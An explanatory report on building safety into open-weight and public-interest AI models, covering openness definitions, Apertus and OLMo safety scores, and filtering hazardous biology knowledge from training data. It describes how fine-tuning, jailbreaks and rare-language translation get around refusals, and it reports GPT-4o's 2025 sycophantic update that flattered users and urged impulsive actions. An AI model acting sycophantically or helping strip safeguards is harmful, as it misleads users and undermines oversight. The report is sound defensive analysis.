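# Building safety into open and public-interest AI models: requirements, training data, benchmarks and release

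## Open weights, open source and public-interest models: what the words mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Companies publish the most widely used ones, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Universities, nonprofits and publicly funded laboratories also publish them, usually on much smaller budgets. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can screen what users type, watch for abuse and replace the model quickly. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run, and those people can retrain the model. Safety work on open-weight models therefore concentrates on properties built into the model itself and on how much effort it takes to remove them.

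### Weights and training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. To run the model, someone needs only the full set of weights and a modest amount of code.

Pretraining gives the weights their values. Developers feed the network an enormous corpus, which for a language model is mostly text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The result is called a "base model". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and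 colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterwards.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a base model on radiology images, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

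Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer shows the model examples of such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. This changes the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, but may leave its underlying knowledge intact. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still hold the explanation in its weights, and anyone who has those weights can fine-tune the model again, toward answering.

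### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access to models. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next step is a hosted model, which people use through an app or by sending requests from their own software, and can sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers. Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open models are published with their data and code as well, with or without limits on use.

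The most important step on this scale for safety is making the weights downloadable. Until then, every request passes through machines that the developer controls. Hosted fine-tuning weakens this control somewhat, since researchers have used it to undermine safeguards, but the host can still watch for that and close the account. Once the weights are available, publishing the data and code as well adds a good deal to what outsiders can study but much less to what they can do with the model.

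People argue mostly about what to call models that go beyond that step. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, completed version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. Because parameters alone are hard to study, the definition requires developers to provide them along with the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

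Developers can meet the Open Source Initiative's requirement for "data information" without releasing all their training data. The organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sort training data by legal constraint. Developers must share data they may legally reshare, say where to find data that others can view or buy, and describe in detail anything they cannot pass on, such as patient records. The organisation argues that a stricter rule would shut open source out of medicine and confine it to the tiny niche of models that need only open data. FOSS Force (2025) reported a year later that the lack of a data requirement was still among critics' main objections, and that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, remained unpersuaded. The critics have a point on safety, because checking whether a filter worked requires the filtered corpus itself, not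 just a description of it.

The definition has two side effects for developers who care about misuse. A licence must allow use "for any purpose", so it cannot forbid harmful uses. BLOOM, a large multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, has a licence that does forbid them, and the Open Source Initiative's volunteers judged that the model would probably pass if its makers changed the terms. Developers must also publish the code they used to filter the training data, which lets outsiders see exactly what the filter looks for. The definition contains no safety requirements of its own, and the Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as "a separate conversation".

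The Linux Foundation's *Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) grades models instead of passing or failing them. It distinguishes two things that are both called "open". Openness is whether the licences let people freely use, change and redistribute each part, and completeness is how many of the parts the developer has released. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. White and colleagues want to make it harder to advertise weights alone as "open source", a practice that critics call openwashing.

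LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) defines 17 components of a model release and three cumulative classes of openness. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including evaluation results and summary cards for the model and its data. Class II, Open Tooling Model, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I, Open Science Model, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from partway through training. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not match any of these classes, because it requires the data-preparation code of Class I but lets a developer withhold some of the data.

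In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers introduced a non-binding vocabulary of four tiers. "Weights Available" covers downloadable models whose licence restricts use, and "Open Weights" those under a true open-source licence. The two upper tiers add training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which helped with the drafting, notes that the text permits developers to withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

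| Label | Code | Training data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available (G7) | To run the model | None required | Yes |
| Open Weights (G7) | To run the model | None required | No |
| Class III (LF AI & Data) | Architecture | Summary card | No |
| Class II (LF AI & Data) | Training, running, evaluation | Summary card | No |
| Open Source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Training, filtering, running | Shareable data, description of the rest | No |
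| Open Source AI (G7) | Training, filtering, running | All, unless sharing is impossible | No |
| Class I (LF AI & Data) | All of it | The datasets, under any licence | No, except on datasets |
| Open Source AI with Open Data (G7) | Training, filtering, running | All, under an open licence | No |

Few prominent models reach the lower half of that table. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available, 20 as Open Weights and none in either open-source tier. Five model families did qualify as open source in the Open Source Initiative's own trial, four of them from nonprofit or research groups and the fifth, T5, from Google. RedMonk surveyed models that compete commercially, and their developers almost always keep the training data private.

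Many people informally call any model they can host themselves "open-weight", whatever its licence, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. This looser sense suits a discussion of safety better than the G7's narrow one, because a licence does not stop someone who means harm from running the model. The legal force of a licence is also uncertain. A Linux Foundation executive told TechTarget that weights are essentially data and contain no copyrightable work.

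### Public interest concerns purpose and governance

A public-interest model is built and governed mainly to serve the public, usually by a public body, university or nonprofit. "Open" describes who can access a model, while "public-interest" describes whom it serves and who is accountable for it, so a model can be one without being the other. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but no public institution has a say in what Meta does next. A national laboratory could train a model for the country's citizens and offer it only through its own website.

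Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that openness without public institutions delivers less than people expect. Free software costs little to copy or run. A large model also costs little to copy, but someone has to pay for the chips to run it, the fine-tuning that makes it useful and the engineers to maintain it, so for most people the weights alone are "inert". They call for public funding of these later stages as well as pretraining, public bodies that host and maintain models, and commitments from private firms on openness and safety. Download figures from May 2025 illustrate the problem: one of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million monthly downloads on the sharing platform Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a comparable OLMo model, both from nonprofits.

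Tan and colleagues answer several objections. One is that the market already supplies cheap access. They rightly reply that a company can withdraw access or tighten its licence whenever it likes. Another is that regulation would be enough, to which they reply that rules can restrain harm but do not build anything. They find it hardest to answer the objection that public technology projects are often slow, badly run or captured by special interests. They concede the worry and cite GPS, the Hubble telescope and CERN as successes. These hand-picked examples show that good public provision is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

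In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, the institute's director, says downloadable weights let people run a model privately, but they still cannot see what it learned from or why it behaves as it does: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." The institute's standard for openness is Class I of the Model Openness Framework, though it would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself, which is looser than the specification's wording. Landay wants universities to do this work because they can plan beyond a product cycle and publish results for others to check.

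Tan and colleagues call mostly for funding and institutions, and Landay mostly for disclosure. A public-interest developer that follows both will publish more than a company would and will probably also run a public service. It can filter and monitor use of that service, as any host can, but it can't do this for copies that other people download.

### What publication changes

A built-in safeguard is a safety property of the weights themselves, such as a trained habit of refusing or the absence of certain knowledge. An external safeguard is applied around the model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, a monitor, or a rule about who may have an account. Companies with hosted models rely heavily on external safeguards. Casper and colleagues think such tools are well worth releasing alongside open weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily disable them.

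A host can also monitor use by checking who its customers are and looking for patterns of misuse, and it can cut people off. The publisher of a downloadable model often does not know who is using it or for what. Running a model locally keeps its use private, which appeals to hospitals but also shields criminals.

Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are released. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy that somebody has saved or rehosted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws.

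A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw a faulty version from everyone who uses it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April, and ChatGPT's users returned to an earlier version without having to do anything. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Had it carried the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked hosts to remove the old one, but the copies people had already downloaded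 would not have changed.

### Marginal risk

How dangerous a particular release is also depends on what people who want to do harm can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Nobody can observe the same world both with and without the release, so any figure is an estimate, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate depends heavily on context.

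The marginal risk of each release in a series can also seem acceptable even when the total added risk does not, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If $R_0$ is the total risk before the series and $R_k$ is the total after the $k$-th release, then, with everything else held fixed, the marginal risk of the $k$-th release is $R_k - R_{k-1}$, and the marginal risks of $n$ releases add up to $R_n - R_0$.

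### Where safety can sit

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can build safety into the training data, the training process, or what it releases alongside the weights.

Choices about data come first and mainly affect what a model knows. If developers remove hazardous knowledge (specific facts or methods that would help someone cause serious harm) from the data before pretraining, the model may never learn it, in which case a later user would have to teach it to the model rather than unlock it.

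Training mainly changes a model's propensities, through refusal training and newer methods that try to make the model resist later changes. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can hope to raise tamper resistance, which is the amount of compute, data and skill needed to undo those safeguards.

Anything released alongside the weights, such as filters, test results, usage guidance and a licence, depends on the cooperation of the person who downloads the model. These measures are still useful, because a hospital or school that adopts a public model will generally want the filter and read the guidance. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* makes the case that the safety of a model in use depends as much on the surrounding system as on the weights. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack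 the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Against the few who have both, the only remaining protections are those built in through the training data and the training itself.

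## Setting the safety requirements before training starts

Outsiders can check a developer's claim that a model is "safe by design" only if the developer writes down, before training, what the finished model must not know or do and which test will show it. Each requirement has to be specific enough that a test can show the model fails it. For example, a developer whose aim is to respect privacy could plant 1,000 invented bank records in the training data and require that the finished model complete none of them.

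Early decisions matter more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the publisher cannot correct downloaded copies later. Even for the next version, the publisher may have to repeat much of the pretraining to change what the model has learned.

### From a list of harms to a list of tests

A developer can work through five decisions: which harms to prevent, who might cause them, which capabilities the model should lack, how hard it should be to restore those capabilities, and which test will settle each point. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, published guidance that helps with most of these decisions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) is written for models near the frontier of capability, which few public-interest models are. It recommends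 lighter measures for weaker models, but a small developer can still use its questions.

A list of harms usually starts with deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons, hacking or fraud. Tse and colleagues add accidents. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and a flaw in a popular base model spreads to every product built on it. They leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a fair reason to omit it from guidance about openness, but a developer is responsible for everything its model does, so its own list should include loss of control if the model will act as an agent.

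*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the manual tests that a Swiss public model went through before release. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, insurgency, influence operations, sexual abuse, hacking, malicious instructions hidden in images or audio, disinformation, bad health advice and defamation of private people. The same list would have been useful before training, when the team could still choose the data to suit it.

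The developer then names the people who might cause each harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- **Ordinary users** run the model as it comes and borrow published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.
- **Skilled developers** have a single powerful machine and free fine-tuning tools.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
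- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

All four groups can download the model, and they also help each other. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model, after which an ordinary user needs no skill to get a version without them. A requirement that stops only ordinary users therefore works only until somebody uploads an altered copy.

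Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions of risk to decide which capabilities the model should lack. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, including careless users and faults in the model. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends, for example, on whether companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. A release crosses the threshold when environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb.

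This is also why they set lower capability thresholds for open weights. A company that hosts a model fairly good at finding software flaws can monitor and restrict its use. If the company publishes the weights, all four kinds of actor get the same skill without those controls, and some can improve it by further training. A level of skill that is tolerable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight one. The developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, which can be much more than it shows in ordinary use. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows with model size, so the developer should estimate it before choosing a size.

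A developer may count the same danger twice if it measures capability on a copy that experts have fine-tuned for misuse, because the measurement already includes part of the effect of tampering. The developer should still allow for the missing account checks and monitoring, but it should not also apply the full discount meant for untampered models.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so the developer has to supply the numbers. The developer also has to decide how to apply societal resilience, which is awkward because resilience differs between countries and downloads cross borders. A Swiss laboratory might reasonably judge that Switzerland could cope with a given model, but people will also download it in places with weaker banks, hospitals and police.

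Requiring a model to lack a capability can also remove useful knowledge if the developer defines the capability too broadly. A doctor, for example, needs a model that knows some virology. Tse and colleagues suggest concentrating on "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether someone can carry out a harm. The leading method for keeping these out of a model is to filter its pretraining data, which requires control over pretraining. Many developers instead start from someone else's base model. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). A developer that does this inherits whatever the base model learned in pretraining and can write requirements only about behaviour.

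Next comes the cost of undoing each safeguard, in compute, data and skill. "Impossible" is not an honest answer, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Marginal risk gives a more useful target. Suppose that restoring a missing capability costs an attacker $c_{\text{undo}}$, and that getting it from another model or source costs $c_{\text{alt}}$. A sensible attacker pays

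$$\min(c_{\text{undo}}, c_{\text{alt}}),$$

so once $c_{\text{undo}}$ exceeds $c_{\text{alt}}$, making this one model harder to alter gives little extra protection. The trouble is that if every developer stops there, $c_{\text{alt}}$ never rises. A public developer might reasonably aim somewhat higher than the cheapest alternative on the worst harms, and accept a low figure for harms that many existing models already make easy.

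Finally, each requirement needs a test with a pass mark, and the developer should set both before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to adjust them to fit. The developer should also state what would trigger a retest, because a pass for a text-only model doesn't cover a version that also reads images. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release.

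### What Apertus designed in

Apertus is the best-documented public attempt to put values into a model from the start. ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026, both in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain the original requirements, most of which concern the rights of people whose words are in the training data.

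Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so a later objection doesn't affect pages already collected. The Apertus team collected the files as they stood in January 2025, starting from the million largest English and the million largest non-English domains in its web data. It then removed all pages from sites that blocked crawlers, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team kept pages from sites where it found no robots.txt file.

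Consent was much harder to respect with images. Xu and colleagues considered keeping only the domains whose robots.txt files they had on record, but this would have discarded roughly 96% of one large collection of web pages with pictures. They instead removed only the domains known to object, which discarded about 2%. Some image datasets no longer record which page a picture came from, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them at all. The team also relied mainly on the datasets' publishers to screen images and audio for harmful content. A blocklist protected the supercomputing centre's network during downloads, but Xu and colleagues say this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent material.

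The rules on personal data are narrow. Software searched the text for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. It skipped code and mathematics, where it raised too many false alarms. People can ask the team to delete other information about them, and the team then updates its filters for the next release. For this reason, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's information page, advises users to download new weights every six months. Updating is voluntary, and the page states that the project provides no output filter in the meantime.

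The team's rule against memorisation comes closest to the kind of requirement described above. During pretraining the team used Goldfish loss, which skips some words when scoring the model's predictions, so that the model is never trained to predict every word of a passage. To test it, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data between 1 and 128 times, then gave the model the start of each and compared its continuation with the original. Even after 128 exposures, the average overlap was no higher than for text the model had never seen. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model closely reproduced 22, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These works also appear all over the web in slightly different layouts, and the method skips different words in each version, so the model can learn the words skipped in one version from another. The model could expose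 a person's details in the same way if many websites have copied them with small variations.

Hazardous knowledge gets much less attention. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they filtered the pretraining data because anyone can train away the refusals of an open-weight model. The same reasoning supports filtering out hazardous knowledge, but the filters they list cover only opt-outs, personal data and toxicity. The toxicity filter covers prejudice, violence and abuse in nine languages and removes the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. None of these filters targets instructions for making a weapon, which may be polite, factual and free of personal data.

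### A charter of values, and who wrote it

For questions without a neutral answer, the Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and privacy. It was first called the Swiss AI Charter and is now called the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). One article requires the AI to refuse harmful requests, and another requires it to leave final decisions to humans and seek no power for itself.

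The researchers consulted the public only after finishing the text. They asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. For the article on preventing harm, 91.3% chose the strongest option, "always/definitely yes". This is somewhat reassuring, but almost anyone will agree that a chatbot should prevent harm. The researchers did not ask how many harmless medical questions a chatbot should refuse to stop one dangerous answer, which is a harder choice. The team says it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

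To train the first version on the charter, the team gave the text to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and had it score possible answers to about 73,000 controversial prompts. The team therefore relied on a Chinese company's model to interpret Swiss values, even though one of the project's aims is independence from such companies. Nobody outside Alibaba can see everything that shaped the model's scoring, even if the team publishes the full charter.

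Version 1.5 has a separate charter stage at the end of training, in which a judge model comments on each answer and the model learns from the comments. Only the smaller model went through it. The team left the stage out for the larger model because it seemed to damage mathematical ability, but discovered after release that an inconsistent software setting was to blame. With the setting fixed, the stage improved charter alignment by only 2.4%. Earlier training on general qualities such as helpfulness had already raised the charter score by more than 20 points in both models. Much of what the charter score measures may therefore be good behaviour expected of any chatbot, and little of it specifically Swiss.

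### OLMo and the published safety scores

Ai2 set itself a different requirement for its OLMo models, that researchers should be able to study everything. The main intended users are scientists. According to *Project Greenhouse*, Ai2 announced OLMo in May 2023 and has since released training data, code and evaluations along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters published with "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency".

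Openness of this kind is valuable for safety because outsiders can trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it, and can reuse those examples. Xu and colleagues took the prompts for Apertus 1.5's preference training from Ai2's Dolci collection, which covers safety, mathematics, code and ordinary chat. In preference training, a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. Reusing the prompts saves a small developer a lot of work, but the developer also inherits Ai2's choice of which requests count as dangerous.

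Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first Apertus models with OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, on HarmBench. In this benchmark, models receive requests for help with things like chemical weapons, cybercrime and harassment, both directly and through human-written jailbreaks. The figures below are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | All attempts | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
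|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.7 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Apertus does reasonably well on direct requests and poorly on jailbreaks. The team chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance, because people can train it away and because pushing too hard on safety makes a model less useful. It relied instead on filters that operators add. I think this is only partly defensible. An ordinary user who can paste in a jailbreak may not be able to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, so jailbreak resistance still stops some people.

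### LawZero's different starting point

The nonprofit LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, wants developers to build a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Software would then block the action if the probability was too high.

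LawZero's main requirement is the absence of a propensity, whereas a filter for weapons knowledge aims at the absence of a capability. The requirement is attractive because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone, but it is hard to test because a model can behave well on every test and still have a tendency that the tests did not reveal. If the weights were released openly, someone could connect a goalless predictor to a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would achieve an aim and then carries out that action. The same person could also leave out a Scientist AI that serves as a check, since it is an external safeguard. LawZero's scientists chose this research goal, which addresses loss of control much more directly than misuse by people.

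### Better incentives, smaller budgets

Supporters of public AI say its developers have better reasons to be careful. Stanford HAI's director, James Landay, worries that a few companies decide whose values go into tools that shape how people think. Tan and colleagues point out that companies often keep their fine-tuning and alignment methods private even when they publish the weights.

The evidence supports the Apertus team on consent and disclosure. The team gave up usable data to respect objections that arrived years late, and it published its failures, including a software mistake in its charter training. Disclosure can still be hard to follow. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the project's public training-data summary, gives the section on general information 82 out of 100 for completeness but 48 for clarity.

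Fully open models show little sign of being better than companies' open-weight models at refusing harmful requests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested 13 fully open models, most of them from public or nonprofit groups, and their overall HarmBench scores ranged from 5 to 51. Seven open-weight models from companies ranged from 11 to 49. Low scores can also make weak models look better at refusing than they are, since they may fail to give harmful help because they fail at many things.

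Money limits what these projects can do. Xu and colleagues trained the larger Apertus 1.5 on half the text, images and audio they had planned, to free computing time for the next model. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. However, safety training itself takes fairly little computing time. The last round of preference training for the larger model took less than 12 hours on 144 of the supercomputer's nodes.

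Testing in many languages is harder to afford. The first Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and its team ran a multilingual safety benchmark in 12. The larger model was fairly consistent across those 12, with severity-weighted scores for crime between 38 and 44, where lower is better. Nobody can infer from these results how it behaves in the other roughly 1,800 languages, which matters because translating a request into a less common language is a known way around refusals. Companies face the same problem, but they can pay more testers and learn from millions of conversations on their own services. Tan and colleagues note that such information stays scattered when many organisations host an open model.

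A model well below the frontier adds little to what a would-be attacker can already download, so its developer can put less effort into preventing the most technical harms. One of the Apertus project's leaders says in CSCS (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, a job that needs trust and good Italian more than frontier ability. But a public model's safeguards protect only the people who use it, and many will choose a stronger model.

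### A worked example

A hypothetical university has government funding to train an 8-billion-parameter text model from scratch for a language with four million speakers. AI Singapore, whose models for Southeast Asian languages appear in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), is also government-funded. Part of the university's list of safety requirements might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

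| Harm | Actor | Requirement | Cost of undoing it | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Skilled developer | The model lacks the bottleneck knowledge | At least as much as adapting another published model | Expert questions: near chance at first, and no better than similar published models after outside experts fine-tune a copy |
| Fraud in the national language | Ordinary user | The model declines direct requests | Low; the university promises no tamper resistance | 500 requests by native speakers: the model helps with at most 5% |
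| Exposure of personal data | Ordinary user | The model does not recite private records | The attacker needs the records from elsewhere | 1,000 invented records, some in several layouts: the model completes none |
| Dangerous medical advice | Hospital with a skilled developer and no ill intent | Warnings survive ordinary fine-tuning | More than three common harmless datasets can do | Same medical questions before and after: errors rise by at most 2 percentage points |

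Fraud is the most difficult risk in the table. Larger models already have more knowledge of biology than this one will, but perhaps few of them can write the language well enough to fool a native speaker. Hernández-Cano and colleagues raise a similar concern about influence operations in less common languages. The model therefore adds the most risk through its fluency, which the university cannot remove because the government is paying for it. The university can train the model to refuse harmful requests, though it should expect some people to undo that training. It can also warn banks and broadcasters before release so that they have time to prepare.

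The 5% limit is also worth asking the public about. A lower limit will probably make the model refuse more honest requests, such as a teacher asking for a sample scam email to show a class. The university could show residents how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses honest ones at several settings, ask which setting they would accept, and then set the limit before training begins.

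## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from the training corpus so that the model never learns it. This is the obvious way for the university in the worked example to keep the bottleneck knowledge for a biological weapon out of its model. Much of the argument about filtering concerns how hard it is for someone who has the weights to teach the model the missing material.

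### A test for missing knowledge

The answers to a public exam on making biological weapons would help people make them, so the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests related knowledge instead. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on biological processes and laboratory techniques. The answers are fairly harmless, but a model that can't answer any of them is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

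O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used WMDP-Bio in *Deep Ignorance*, an unusually thorough public experiment on filtering. A model can sometimes pick the right option through test-taking tricks without knowing any biology, so the researchers also gave the test in a "cloze" form. In this form, the model never sees the four options side by side, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question.

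The benchmark comes with a library of scientific papers, including 24,453 that contain the proxy knowledge. The library also has about 60,000 papers on general biology, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the experiment the nonprofit ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers used the proxy papers both to build the filter and to attack it.

A low score on multiple-choice questions is only indirect evidence of safety, because the questions test what a model can recognise, while an attacker needs practical help over many steps.

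### A keyword list, then a classifier

The team needed a filter that took little enough computation to run on more than 400 million documents. It first had a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, compile about 6,000 terms characteristic of the proxy papers. Software then searched every document for these terms, flagged any that contained two or more, and passed the rest, about 92% of the corpus, without further checks. This simple text search runs on ordinary processors.

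A word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as advice about covering your mouth when you cough, so the second stage assesses the meaning of each flagged document. A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, estimates the probability that the document contains proxy knowledge. The developer removes documents above a chosen threshold and returns the rest to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 examples, which included proxy papers, general biology and ordinary text.

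Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The complete filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $11,500, which any university that can pretrain a model can afford.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens were general web text and the last 50 billion a higher-quality mix with more specialist material. The models differed only in the filtering:

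- **The baseline** learned from the unfiltered corpus.
- **The strong filter** removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. It never used the classifier.
- **The weak filter** did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final one. There it removed 4.96% of documents and filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

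Both filters brought WMDP-Bio scores close to guessing, while the baseline scored about 50%. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, EleutherAI reports a slight loss for the strong filter and no notable loss for the weak one. Because removing nearly a tenth of the corpus had so little effect on general ability, the team came to see removing too little as a more common danger than removing too much.

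Next the researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned them on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed below the baseline's. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it approaches a forbidden subject, to an unfiltered model. That model returned to the baseline's score after a little of the same fine-tuning. Its score also recovered after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which did not raise the filtered models' scores. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on harmless text should therefore not restore the hazardous biology knowledge by accident.

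Companies filter too, but publish few details. According to OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. EleutherAI found that none of the companies that mentioned such filtering described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. Stella Biderman, one of the experiment's leaders, told Fortune that companies withhold these details for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. A public-interest developer with a lawful corpus has less reason for secrecy and can publish them.

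### What survives and what is lost

A filter's quality depends on its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents it removes.

Take a corpus of 400 million documents in which one in a thousand, or 400,000, is hazardous. Suppose the keyword list flags 8.42% of all documents, as in the experiment, and has a recall of 98%. Suppose the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (These rates are invented for illustration, as is the number of hazardous documents.) A hazardous document disappears only if both stages catch it, so the number that survive is

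$$400{,}000 \times (1 - 0.98 \times 0.95) = 27{,}600.$$

The keyword list flags 33.7 million documents, of which about 33.3 million are harmless. The classifier wrongly removes 1% of those, or about 333,000.

| Filter | Hazardous documents that survive | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 8,000 | 33.3 million |
| Classifier on every document | 20,000 | 4.0 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 27,600 | 0.33 million |

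Using a keyword list followed by a classifier discards far less harmless text than using the list alone, but lets more hazardous text through. In practice, the classifier would probably make more mistakes than this on flagged documents, because the keyword list has already let the easy ones through. A developer that cares most about preventing the worst harms, and has text to spare, may do better with the list alone.

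The 27,600 hazardous documents that get past the filter slightly outnumber the 24,453 papers that the researchers used to attack their own models. A model will learn much less from documents scattered among 400 million others than from a concentrated set, and many of the missed documents will mention the subject only in passing. But a filter that catches 93% of hazardous documents can still leave a good deal of hazardous material for a model to learn from.

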